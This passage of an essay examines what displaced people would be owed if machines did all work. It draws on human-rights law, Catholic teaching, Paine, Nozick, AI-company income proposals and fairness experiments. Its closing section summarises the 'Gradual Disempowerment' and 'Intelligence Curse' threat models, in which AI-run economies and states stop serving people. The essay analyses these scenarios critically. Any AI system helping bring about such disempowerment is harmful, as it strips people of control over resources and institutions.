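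In 1939 Hitler authorised a secret Nazi programme to kill patients in institutions. Doctors selected victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do. Staff had gassed about 70,000 people by August 1941, when Hitler halted the gassings. Killings by drugs and starvation continued until the end of the war. Historians estimate about 250,000 deaths in all.

The contribution argument does not imply any of this, and many of its supporters would be appalled by Hoche. But some of the victims died because staff stopped feeding them, and a right to life does little to protect people who have no claim to food. This history is also a reason not to let officials grade people by usefulness, even for a milder purpose. Hoche appealed to scarcity, and a society with 20,000 units would not have that excuse.

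### What human-rights law promises

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 25 gives everyone a right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being, including food, clothing, housing and medical care. It adds a right to security in unemployment, sickness, disability, old age and other loss of livelihood "in circumstances beyond his control".

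The Declaration is not a treaty, but the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) binds the states that ratify it. It recognizes that everyone, whether or not they have worked, has a right to social security, to an adequate and continuously improving standard of living, and to the benefits of scientific progress. Its preamble derives these rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person". States may not discriminate by property or birth, so the 95 have the same rights as the owners.

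Even so, the drafters clearly expected most people to live on wages. In the Covenant, states recognise a right to the opportunity to earn a living by freely chosen work, and commit to pursuing "full and productive employment". The Covenant also requires that pay provide a decent living for workers and their families. Article 25 of the Declaration treats unemployment as one of several misfortunes that interrupt a working life.

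Under full automation, that misfortune would be the normal condition. The 95 would qualify for security because the machines that replaced them are beyond their control. A government could no longer give them productive employment, but it could give them an adequate standard of living more easily than before. It would owe them an adequate amount, but not an equal one. The Covenant's rising standard is a reason to raise the minimum as output grows, but it doesn't set the size of the increase.

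### Catholic teaching on dignity and work

Religious writers have reached a similar view of status from different premises. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on AI, warns that equating human intelligence too closely with AI can lead people to value one another by the work they can perform. It holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, and that an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering all keep that worth in full. The note adds that nobody may violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency, and that technology that worsens inequality is not true progress.

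Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Vatican released on 25 May 2026. He signed it exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which defended a worker's right to a living wage. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), Leo XIV warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, concentrating power and turning people into data points.

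A living wage doesn't help people whom nobody wants to employ. The obvious substitute is to give them money, but in *Laudato si'* (2015) Pope Francis wrote that people have a vocation to work and that giving the poor money should always be a provisional solution. Under full automation it would be permanent. A Catholic could oppose full automation for that reason, or look for the vocation in care, study and worship. Neither response justifies withholding the money, because the Church also teaches that people's worth doesn't depend on the work they can do.

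### Why humans should have equal status

Critics complain that theories of equal status never explain why people have it. If dignity comes from reason, why don't people who reason better have more of it? Rawls answered by comparing people to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. In his view, everyone whose capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of the good is above some minimum has the same basic status. On this view, a machine wouldn't outrank people merely by reasoning better than they do.

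This leaves the problem of people who fall below the minimum. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan (1996) discusses humans with congenital impairments so severe that they lack self-consciousness and hardly respond to anyone. He suggests that the usual arguments for compensating people for natural disadvantages may not apply to them. Nussbaum and Kittay want to include them, because they are human or because someone is a parent to them. Critics ask why species or family ties should matter so much. The religious answer avoids this problem only for believers.

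Not every subject-centred theory provides secure rights either. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare, but as Buchanan points out, they may deny rights to someone so disabled that recognising her rights would lower total welfare. They would be generous to the 95, because a hungry person gains more from a unit than an owner does. But if a machine could get more well-being from each unit than any person could, the same reasoning would favour the machine.

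These are serious gaps in the theory, but they don't favor the owners. The 95 also have whatever gives the owners equal status with one another. Nobody has proposed that human dignity comes from owning machines, which is the only relevant difference between the two groups.

### Who has to supply the goods

Another objection, from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, is that a right to food doesn't by itself establish who must provide it, whereas a right not to be attacked requires everyone to refrain from attacking. She argues that until some institution assigns the duty to provide food, a hungry person has nobody to hold to account, and the supposed right is closer to an aspiration.

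The United Nations Covenant assigns the duty to states, each of which must act "to the maximum of its available resources" to realise these rights progressively. A state can raise the money through taxes. In the 100-person society, a person who didn't receive her 12 units could then complain to the tax office. If there were no tax office, Quong's argument for enforcing a joint duty to aid would be a reason to create one.

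This works best when the owners and the 95 live under the same government. Suppose the five owners and their machines are in one country and the 95 are in another. The government of the 95 must use the maximum of its available resources, but it has almost none. The Covenant calls for international assistance and cooperation without fixing an amount. It also binds only states that have ratified it. The United States, where several leading AI companies are based, signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

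## Common ownership of what machines are made from

Suppose two sisters inherit an orchard, and one stays to pick the fruit while the other moves to the city. The sister who stays deserves pay for her work, but she also owes something to her sister, who owns half the trees. A co-owner can have a claim without working or being in need.

The 95 might be in a similar position. The machines contain metal, run on energy and stand on land, none of which the five owners made. The people who designed them relied on centuries of mathematics and engineering, and companies trained the AI that runs them on what millions of people wrote. The argument from common ownership is this:

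1. Everyone has an equal share in some of what the machines are made from.
2. People who use what others partly own owe them a fair return.
3. The owners use these things to make 20,000 units a year.
4. So the owners owe everyone an equal share of whatever part of the 20,000 units is due to these things.

To turn this argument into a number of units, we need to know what belongs to everyone and how much of the output is due to it.

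### Paine's ground-rent

Thomas Paine gave the classic version of the argument in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the earth in its natural, uncultivated state was "the common property of the human race". Nobody made it, so nobody had a better claim to it than anyone else. A farmer who drains a marsh can't separate the improvement from the land, so when people began to farm, they came to own both. Paine accepted this, but he thought the farmer rightfully owned only the value of the improvement and owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself.

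Paine wanted to leave land with its owners and tax estates at 10% when the owner died, or more if the heirs were not close family. The money would pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Rich people would receive it too, because Paine saw it as compensation for an inheritance that everyone had lost.

The main objection is that land nobody owned did not therefore belong to everybody. An empty park bench belongs to none of the people walking past, and the first to sit down doesn't have to pay the others. Paine could reply that a person who takes a bench for an hour leaves other benches free, while a child born into a country where people have already claimed all the land has nowhere to hunt or farm. This is a good reply, but it bases the child's claim on what she lost rather than on common ownership. Hunting and gathering may not have provided much, so she may be owed little.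 Paine himself set a low minimum, that nobody born into a civilized society should be worse off than if he had been born before it.

He also thought that cultivation had made the earth ten times as valuable, which would mean that a tenth of its value came from nature. If a tenth of the machines' output came from land in its natural state, each of the 100 people would have a claim to 20 units. The right figure could be much higher under full automation. Machines can make more machines but not more land, and if they compete with crops for space, as Barnett expects, rents will rise.

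### Inherited knowledge

Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght extended the argument from land to knowledge in their 2017 book on basic income. They argue that most of what people earn today is a gift from nature, from past inventors and savers, and from those who worked out how to organize a modern society. No one alive did anything to deserve these gifts, yet some people receive far more of them than others, mostly through well-paid jobs, which Van Parijs had already described as scarce assets. They propose a basic income to give everyone a fair share.

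They rely partly on Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. Simon compared incomes in the poorest and richest countries and concluded that about 90% of income in the richest came from what he called social capital, which is largely stored knowledge. The same method gives the same figure for the 100-person society, where output rose from 2,000 units to 20,000. But the owners would say that the extra 18,000 units came from their machines. The comparison shows that today's workers didn't produce the difference by themselves, but not how much of it is due to the machines and how much to the knowledge that went into them.

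Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge. AI, for example, uses a logic of ones and zeros that Leibniz and Boole developed centuries ago. They argue that science is a practice that people have kept up over many generations for everyone's benefit, and that one of its norms is that those who draw on shared knowledge should also add to it. Sharing research findings may not be enough, and may be unsafe if a technology is dangerous, so developers should share the material benefits.

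The claim is harder to defend for knowledge than for land, because fencing a field stops others from farming it, but using Boole's logic doesn't stop others from using it. Robert Nozick denied that people owe anything in return for benefits of this kind. He imagined neighbours who set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street, and argued that a man who has enjoyed listening from his window doesn't have to take a turn himself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers, unlike the listener, actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

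That distinction helps, but using free knowledge, however actively, still takes nothing from anyone. The 95 lack a chip factory, and a textbook on chip design isn't much use without one. The appeal to inherited knowledge is therefore more persuasive as a reply to owners who say "we made all this ourselves" than as proof that the 95 own some definite part of it.

### The writing that trained AI

Claims based on training data have become popular because they seem to make everyone a supplier. *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, whose signatories promise some of their income or wealth to basic-income projects, includes the sentence "We all made AI possible." According to Gizmodo, the American senator Bernie Sanders similarly argues that AI companies built their systems from the intellectual and creative output of all humanity.

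Common ownership can mean that writers should be paid for what they supplied, or that the world's writing is a commons like Paine's land. The difference matters a lot to the 95. Suppose 6,000 units are due to training data, and ten of the 100 people wrote 90% of it. If the units go to writers in proportion to what they wrote, the ten get 540 each and the other 90 get fewer than 7 on average, which is not enough for a decent life. A child who has written nothing gets nothing. Equal shares would give everyone 60, but we can't justify them by saying that each person helped.

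Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the two approaches lead to similar conclusions in practice. Almost everyone contributes something to modern technology, including miners, teachers, taxpayers and railway workers. Since no one can work out how much each person contributed, they argue that spreading the benefits widely is the best way to give everyone what they are owed. This is sensible where contributions are unknown, but it doesn't cover infants, who we know have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that children's claims may have to rest on the older inheritance instead.

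The companies could also object that people put their writing online for others to read, often under terms that let a website reuse it, and that they still have their writing after the companies use it. A writer might reply that she agreed only to let people read her work, which did not include using it to help build her replacement. If she holds a copyright, she may have an ordinary legal claim, but it would give nothing to people who never wrote anything.

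It is also unclear how long such a claim lasts. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. If later machines learn mostly from experiments and from one another, human writing will be like the seed corn a farmer borrowed for his first crop. The lender should get the corn back with generous interest, but probably not a share of every harvest forever. The investor who went without 500 units to build a machine was in the same position, so it would be inconsistent to let the writer's claim run indefinitely while the investor's runs out.

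### If common inputs account for 30%

Suppose that land, knowledge and data together account for 30% of output. That is 6,000 of the 20,000 units, or 60 for each of the 100 people, five times what a decent life requires. The owners also get 60 each, as co-owners of the land, knowledge and data. They keep the other 14,000 units, so each has 2,860 in total.

| Part of output due to common inputs | Each of the 95 gets | Each of the 5 owners gets |
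|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 | 3,772 |
| 10% (Paine's estimate for land) | 20 | 3,620 |
| 30% | 60 | 2,860 |
| 90% (Simon's estimate for rich countries) | 180 | 580 |
| 100% | 200 | 200 |

A share of 6% would pay for the same floor that the argument from need supports. With a larger share, the 95 would get more than that floor, and the amount they receive would grow with output. If better machines made 40,000 units and common inputs still accounted for 30%, everyone would get 120 units.

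The 30% was an assumption, and land's contribution is hard to measure. One way is to ask what would happen without land. The machines would have nowhere to stand and output would fall to zero, which seems to make land responsible for all 20,000 units. But output would also fall nearly to zero without the machines. Behrle found this problem of joint production among workers, and it is no easier to solve when some of the inputs are land and theorems.

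An auction would be more practical. If the 100 people leased out their land, minerals and energy each year, the winning bids would show what they were worth to their users. This works for anything scarce, but it puts the price of Boole's logic at zero, because nobody bids for something that everyone can use for free. Land and energy might well bring in 30% if machines had made everything else cheap. But someone who wants 90% has to rely on inherited knowledge, where the claim is weakest.

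### Nozick: how people came to own things

Nozick thought it was a mistake to start by asking what share each person should have. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he argued that people may keep whatever they acquired justly, however unequal the result. Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, divides the theory into three principles:

- **Acquisition:** people are entitled to unowned things that they take or create without violating anyone's entitlements.
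- **Transfer:** people are entitled to what others give or sell them without force or fraud.
- **Rectification:** if someone breaks either of these rules, the victims are entitled to compensation.

Nye explains the appeal of the theory with an example set on a desert island. Mary works hard gathering coconuts and gives many of them to her partner, Martin. Kevin, whose own partner gathered none, takes half of Martin's. This seems wrong even though Martin did no work, because the coconuts were Mary's to give. The infant who inherited her father's machines is in Martin's position. She has done nothing to deserve 4,000 units a year, but the theory doesn't require her to.

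On Nozick's view, the 95 own nothing jointly with the owners unless somebody gave them a share, because the land originally belonged to no one and whoever claimed it could keep it or sell it.

A claim to unowned land needs a justification because it obliges everyone else to stay off. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that taking land does others no injury if "enough, and as good" remains for them. Nozick adopted a weaker condition, known as the Lockean proviso, that taking something must not leave other people worse off than if it had stayed free for anyone to use. Under this condition, someone may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, but a researcher who makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals may refuse to sell it, because the people who go without it are no worse off than if he had never made it.

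Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a real case that resembles the researcher's. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps for difficult births. They kept the forceps secret for more than three generations, hiding them under drapes while they worked. On Nozick's test, the women who died without the forceps had lost nothing that was theirs. Most people will still feel that something went badly wrong, though the Chamberlens may have failed in a duty to help rather than stolen anything.

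Under the proviso, land matters more to the 95 than machines do. Nozick said the proviso doesn't cover losses from competition. If a machine makes a woman's work worthless, she is like a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop. But if the owners also hold all the land, she can't go back to farming, and the proviso does cover that loss.

How much they owe her depends on what her situation is compared with. With the old tools and fields she made 20 units a year. But if nobody had ever owned land, people might have taken less care of it, and she might have made only 8. Nozick's test would then guarantee her only 8 units, less than a decent life requires. G. A. Cohen objected that this standard is arbitrary. The 95 might have claimed the land first, or all 100 might have owned it together, and either way the 95 would be much better off than if nobody had owned it.

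The owners could also satisfy the proviso without paying anything, by giving back enough land and old tools for the 95 to make 20 units each by hand. The 95 would then be no worse off than before, but the owners would keep everything the machines produce.

### Nye's case for libertarians

Nye argues that libertarians should support action against technological displacement even if they accept Nozick's principles. He was writing about workers who had already lost out. Average hourly pay in the United States, adjusted for inflation, peaked at $23.68 in 1973 and was $22.65 in 2018, and Nye blames much of this on automation. His arguments also apply to full automation, some better than others.

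One of them concerns past injustice. Suppose Andrew steals baby Barbara's inheritance and adds it to the trust fund of his son Aaron, who knows nothing about the theft. If Barbara would otherwise die of poverty, it seems right to take the money back from Aaron. Nye points out that almost any fortune involves force or fraud if we trace it back far enough, and that many poor workers descend from people who lost their land or their freedom. Nobody can calculate who owes what to whom, so he proposes raising the incomes of vulnerable people as the best available approximation. The example of the 100-person society doesn't include this history, and if the five owners and their ancestors never cheated anyone, the 95 are owed nothing under this argument.

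Another argument against the owners starts from the libertarian premise that taxes for anything beyond a minimal state are theft. Governments used such taxes to pay for much of the research behind AI, so libertarians should agree that the taxpayers deserve restitution. But restitution normally means returning what someone took, perhaps with interest. Someone whose grandmother paid $300 towards computer science would not obviously be owed enough to live on.

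Nye's best argument is based on a shipwreck. Five people are swimming towards an island with plenty of coconuts. Bill, who happened to fall in closest to the shore, arrives first and claims the whole island. He will let the others land only if they become his slaves or give up their limbs. Surely Bill isn't entitled to do this just because he got there first. Nye concludes that people may not refuse to help others escape destitution if they can easily do so and their own wealth traces back to an acquisition that left those others without the means to escape it. He calls this the Sufficiency Proviso.

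The five owners are in Bill's position if they hold the land and everything else the 95 would need to support themselves. The owners can easily help, since paying for the floor takes 6% of output. A strict follower of Nozick might object that the 95 have lost nothing, because they could have been destitute in a world without property too. But by the same reasoning, Bill could turn the swimmers away if the island would have fed them badly without an owner, and few people would accept that.

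The 95 get less under the Sufficiency Proviso than under common ownership. They get enough to escape destitution, which might be 12 units or only what they need to survive, and the owners keep the rest. This is still a significant result, because many people expect the theory behind the proviso to leave the 95 with nothing.

Nye also argues that libertarians should accept a Green New Deal because greenhouse gases harm people without their consent, and that its projects would employ displaced workers. Under full automation, machines would build the wind turbines, so a Green New Deal would protect the 95 from climate change but not pay them.

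### Ownership and reciprocity

The French economist Guillaume Allègre objects that the appeal to common ownership avoids the question of reciprocity. This is a serious problem in an economy that depends on labour, because a field produces very little until somebody ploughs it. If a surfer receives a dividend from the common land, the farmers who work there may ask why they should respect his title when he does nothing for them, and calling the payment rent doesn't answer them.

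White replied that reciprocity applies to the benefits of cooperation, not to resources that nobody produced. That covers bare land, but inherited knowledge is less clear, because people produced it by cooperating and other people have to teach it and keep it up to date.

Under full automation, no farmers remain to raise Allègre's objection. Only the owners could raise it, and they do no more work than the surfer. In the case of knowledge, the objection even counts against them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's norm that people who draw on the common stock should add to it is a principle of reciprocity, and the owners have drawn on that stock most.

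### Claims from abroad

Paine said the earth belonged to the human race, but he designed his fund for a single nation. If what machines are made from belongs to everyone, it is hard to see why only the owners' fellow citizens should benefit. People all over the world helped develop mathematics, and the metals in a chip come from several continents.

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this partly on the tree of knowledge and partly on human rights, which give people a claim to technology when they need it for things like health and education. That claim is strong, but it ends once people's rights are fulfilled. The duty of beneficence continues beyond that point, because people who can do enormous good with little sacrifice ought to do it.

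Luck also matters, because no child chooses where to be born, and a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. Finally, countries enforce the rules of the world economy on one another, and hardly anyone can escape them. If justice applies to the rules of a single society because they are enforced and hard to escape, it should apply to these rules too.

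Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some of these arguments are controversial. Many people think it unfair that birthplace matters so much but deny that they have a duty to correct it. The case also has trouble covering everyone, since fishers on a remote island, for example, may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that a fully universal claim may depend on Paine's view that natural resources are owned in common, but they think there is a strong practical case for including everyone even without it.

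Their answer is more useful on who has to pay. If the 95 live in a poor country whose government can't support them, the duty passes to others who can, including the companies that control the technology. These companies may have to do more than their fair share if governments do nothing.

Including everyone makes each share smaller. Suppose 900 people live outside the 100-person society and own no machines. If the 6,000 units due to common inputs belong to all 1,000 people, each gets 6 units, half of what a decent life requires. Giving each person 12 would take 60% of the output. If foreigners had equal claims, a citizen among the 95 would get 6 units instead of 60. This helps explain why politicians who justify such payments by appealing to humanity's shared knowledge tend to promise the money to their own voters.

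Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much people are owed and whether the shares should be equal. They reject only the view that inventors and companies may keep all the benefits. Inventors may still receive more than others, and cheap access to a product can sometimes be enough. The five owners would violate this principle if they took everything, but probably not if they paid each of the other 995 people 12 units and kept the rest, which is 1,612 each.

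### What current proposals assume

Several leaders of AI companies now say that people will need some income that doesn't come from work. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals by how much control they would give people over the capital that produces the income. Philanthropy gives them none. With a universal basic income, people receive cash, and their only control is voting for the politicians who tax the companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in the companies and pays out the dividends. With universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves.

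Shares of computing are not on their list, and universal high income appears only in a footnote, as a possible name for a UBI when the economy is growing explosively. With those two added, the proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What people receive | Who controls the capital | Moral ground it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI from taxes | Cash | Companies | Need or equal status |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends | The state | Common ownership |
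| Universal basic capital | Shares | Each citizen | Common ownership, or an equal start in life |
| Shares of computing | Use of AI, which they may sell | Depends on the design | An equal share of productive resources |
| Universal high income | A large amount of cash | Companies | None stated |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects long-term income support to become necessary for many workers if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, and mentions capital accounts as another option. He writes about providing for people and sharing the benefits, but doesn't say that people already own any of the wealth. Need is the most natural justification for this support, since it would begin only once people had lost their livelihoods.

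His company goes a little further and proposes giving every American a capital account, which the government could fund partly with shares in AI companies (Anthropic, 2026). It doesn't yet endorse a UBI or an AI wealth fund, but it lists both as candidates if unemployment passes historical peaks. It also accepts that AI companies with transformative returns have "an obligation to ensure those returns are broadly shared". It doesn't explain whether they have this obligation because they used what belonged to others or because they could afford to share.

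Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was a well-known supporter of UBI, but on 30 April 2026 he said in an interview that he no longer believed in it as much. Weeks quotes him as now preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Earlier that month, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund. The company says the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, whatever their starting wealth, in a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as exploratory.

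These proposals would make people owners, but they don't claim that people are owners already. A government can buy shares for its citizens because they are poor, just as it can buy them food. Sanders does make that stronger claim, saying in June that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. His bill would put half of the shares in large AI companies into a public fund.

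Fortune (2026) reported that the bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and that Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. A 5% dividend would bring in $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. Altman has floated a much smaller stake, with leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). At the same valuations and dividend rate, that would pay each American about $100 a year.

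Neither stake comes close to replacing a wage today, though both would grow with the companies. Sanders's bill also doesn't match its justification. If AI is built on the knowledge of all humanity, the $350 billion should be split among about 8.3 billion people, or roughly $42 each.

Altman's other idea, universal basic compute, would give everyone "a slice of GPT-7's compute", as he puts it in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. The idea resembles Van Parijs's equal plots of land, which Lazy could trade away. It suits people who want to make something with their share, but most of the 95 would probably sell theirs to buy food, and their income would fall if the price of computing fell. A cash payment would protect them better from that risk, and a share in the company would give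 them a vote.

Elon Musk calls for "universal HIGH INCOME" checks from the federal government and argues that robots will produce so much that the checks won't cause inflation, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted in February that he had said little else about what this income would look like. He repeated the prediction at the White House in September.

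Growth could make a basic income high. A 60% tax paid for 12 units each in the old economy and would pay for 120 each with the machines. But someone still has to levy the tax, and Musk gives no reason why the owners would owe it. He predicts that people will be rich without showing that they have a right to be. If the checks never arrived, his forecast would be wrong, but it wouldn't prove that the owners had broken an obligation.

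## Whether the claims would be honoured

Even if every argument for paying the 95 is sound, they could still receive nothing. A tenant can win a court case against her landlord and never see the money, because he has moved abroad and nobody will pursue him. Whether the 95 are paid depends partly on what other people think of those who don't work, and partly on who can withhold their food.

### How people judge those who do not work

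In 2000 the sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed that people use five criteria to decide who deserves help: control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need. Applied to a welder whom machines replaced and to her grandson, who has never had a job, they come out like this:

| Criterion | People seem more deserving if | The welder | Her grandson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | their hardship isn't their own doing | Yes | Yes |
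| Attitude | they are grateful and docile | Depends on her | Depends on him |
| Reciprocity | they have contributed or are trying to | Yes, for decades | No |
| Identity | they resemble the people judging them | Yes, if her judges once worked beside her | Perhaps not |
| Need | they really need help | Yes | Yes |

These criteria describe how people judge, not how they ought to. The attitude criterion is a problem for anyone with a claim of justice, because a man who demands his 12 units as a right will seem less deserving than one who begs for them.

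Effort has an especially strong influence. *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) describes an experiment with about 1,000 people in each of the United States and Denmark. Each participant read about a man on welfare. In one version he had always worked until he lost his job through injury, and he was keen to find another. In a second he was lazy and didn't want to look for work, and a third gave no details. Participants then said whether the rules should be stricter for people like him. Americans were more sceptical than Danes when they had no details, but the two nations gave practically the same answers when they did, favouring the injured man and opposing the lazy one.

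According to *Who Deserves Help* (2012), by Petersen and several colleagues, some earlier researchers attributed the emphasis on effort to American individualism. Aarøe and Petersen think the cause is much older. In their view, our ancestors did well by sharing with people who would return the favour, so people still look for signs that a recipient wants to give something back. The experiment doesn't test this evolutionary explanation, but it makes a purely American one unlikely.

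Full automation would remove those signs, because nobody can be keen to find a job, or too lazy to take one, when there are no jobs. The 95 would then be like the man in the version without details, and their treatment might depend on the stereotypes held in their country.

### Six dollars and a lottery

In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) had 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians each decide whether to redistribute real money between a pair of workers. The workers were 1,334 people recruited online to do small tasks, and in each pair one was given $6 and the other nothing. In some pairs, a lottery had picked the winner. In others, the more productive worker had won. In the rest, a lottery had picked the winner, but each dollar given to the loser cost the winner two.

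| Share of spectators who divided the money equally | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| More productive worker won | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Lottery, with wasteful redistribution | 58.1% | 76.0% |

People's choices depended heavily on the reason for the inequality and little on waste. Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how many people hold each of three views of fairness. Meritocrats, who accept inequality due to productivity but not to luck, were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians. Libertarians, who accept both, made up 29.4% and 13.8%. Egalitarians, who accept neither, made up 15.3% and 35.6%.

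A meritocrat's opinion of the five owners will depend on whether their income looks more like a reward for good work or the result of luck. A meritocrat might accept the income of an owner who designed her machines, but would be less likely to accept that of her heirs. In *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice*, Lu (2024) ran a similar experiment in which some workers' earnings came from their parents, and found that Americans strongly disliked inequality that arose this way. American opinion could therefore turn against the owners a generation after automation.

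This might not happen everywhere. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that views differ between countries mainly on whether inequality due to luck is fair. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck, so calling the owners lucky would not win much support for the 95 there.

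All these spectators were dividing a small bonus, and no worker would starve without it. They might have been more generous if one of the workers had been hungry. But both workers had done the task, which the 95 will not have done.

### Is losing to a machine bad luck?

People can regard a worker as blameless without thinking that anyone has treated her unfairly. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that showing Americans a story about automation did not increase their support for government intervention. Participants did not see automation as particularly unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in automating.

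They may see it as a fair defeat. In a large survey of Americans, *The Talent Paradox* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) found that people accept inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck, even after accounting for how much control they believe a person has over each. If people think the better producer should win even though no one chooses to be less capable than a machine, the 95 may get less sympathy than flood victims would. But a machine's talent isn't its owner's, and it is unclear whether people would distinguish the two.

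Recent polls suggest that Americans do want to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, preferably by creating new jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) surveyed 6,594 Americans in March 2026. Asked what the government should put first, 58% chose helping these workers, even at the expense of technology companies' profits, and 20% chose helping those companies to innovate. Asked how to protect people from job losses, 54% chose creating well-paid jobs, 17% giving people money, and 15% no intervention.

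*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the report a Democratic Party messaging document. The wording of the question about profits does lean against the companies. But Trump voters also chose helping workers, by 50% to 24%, and the question about jobs and money doesn't mention companies.

Support for cash rises when people don't have to choose between cash and jobs. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 59% of voters would back a tax on AI companies to fund a UBI, though 74% would back one to fund new jobs. Opinion was already divided before the recent advances in AI. In 2017 Pew Research Center found that 60% of Americans favoured a guaranteed income if machines came to do many human jobs, but Gallup then found that only 48% favoured a UBI for workers displaced by AI.

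Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most popular view was that all citizens should own the machines in equal shares. Yet people preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, and even among the young, fewer than 30% thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests.

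These answers come from people who grew up when having a job was normal. Hardly anyone calls a child or a pensioner lazy, because nobody expects them to work. If nobody expected anyone to work, people might stop suspecting the jobless of idleness, and a guaranteed job doing what machines do better might seem pointless. The jobless may fare worst partway through the shift to full automation, when 60 of the 100 still work and can look down on the other 40.

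### When governments and firms no longer need people

Governments and employers look after people partly out of sympathy and partly because they need them. During the Boer War, British army doctors rejected many volunteers as unfit, and the alarm this caused helped persuade Parliament in 1906 to let councils provide school meals. Technology companies give engineers free lunches because rivals would like to hire them. If machines do the fighting and the engineering, governments and companies will no longer have these reasons to look after people.

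Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies this way even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but they don't do so automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they can't run without human labour and thought.
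3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one system cause losses in others, as when companies use their wealth to get laws that make them wealthier.
6. If this goes far enough, people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

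Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. For the 95, the floor of 12 units would be relative disempowerment, and "owners take all" would be absolute disempowerment.

The argument that people's influence would weaken is more convincing for strikes than for votes. A strike by people whose work nobody needs achieves nothing, but their votes count as much as anyone's. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how a government that wanted to ignore voters would avoid being voted out.

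*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. People who noticed this might interrupt that progress. This is a fair objection to a forecast, but it doesn't help the 95, whose machines already do everything.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from 2025. They worry more about powerful people than about power passing to AI. Their argument is roughly this:

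1. Governments and companies invest in people who bring them money, through taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power, through votes or revolt.
2. Once AI can do nearly all work, the money comes from AI instead.
3. AI can also watch and police the population, so a revolt is less likely to succeed.
4. So governments and companies lose most of their reasons to invest in people.
5. Without those reasons, they will tend to stop.

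Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers for their children. Drago and Laine answer that, whatever the demand for teachers, nobody in power gains by paying for schools.

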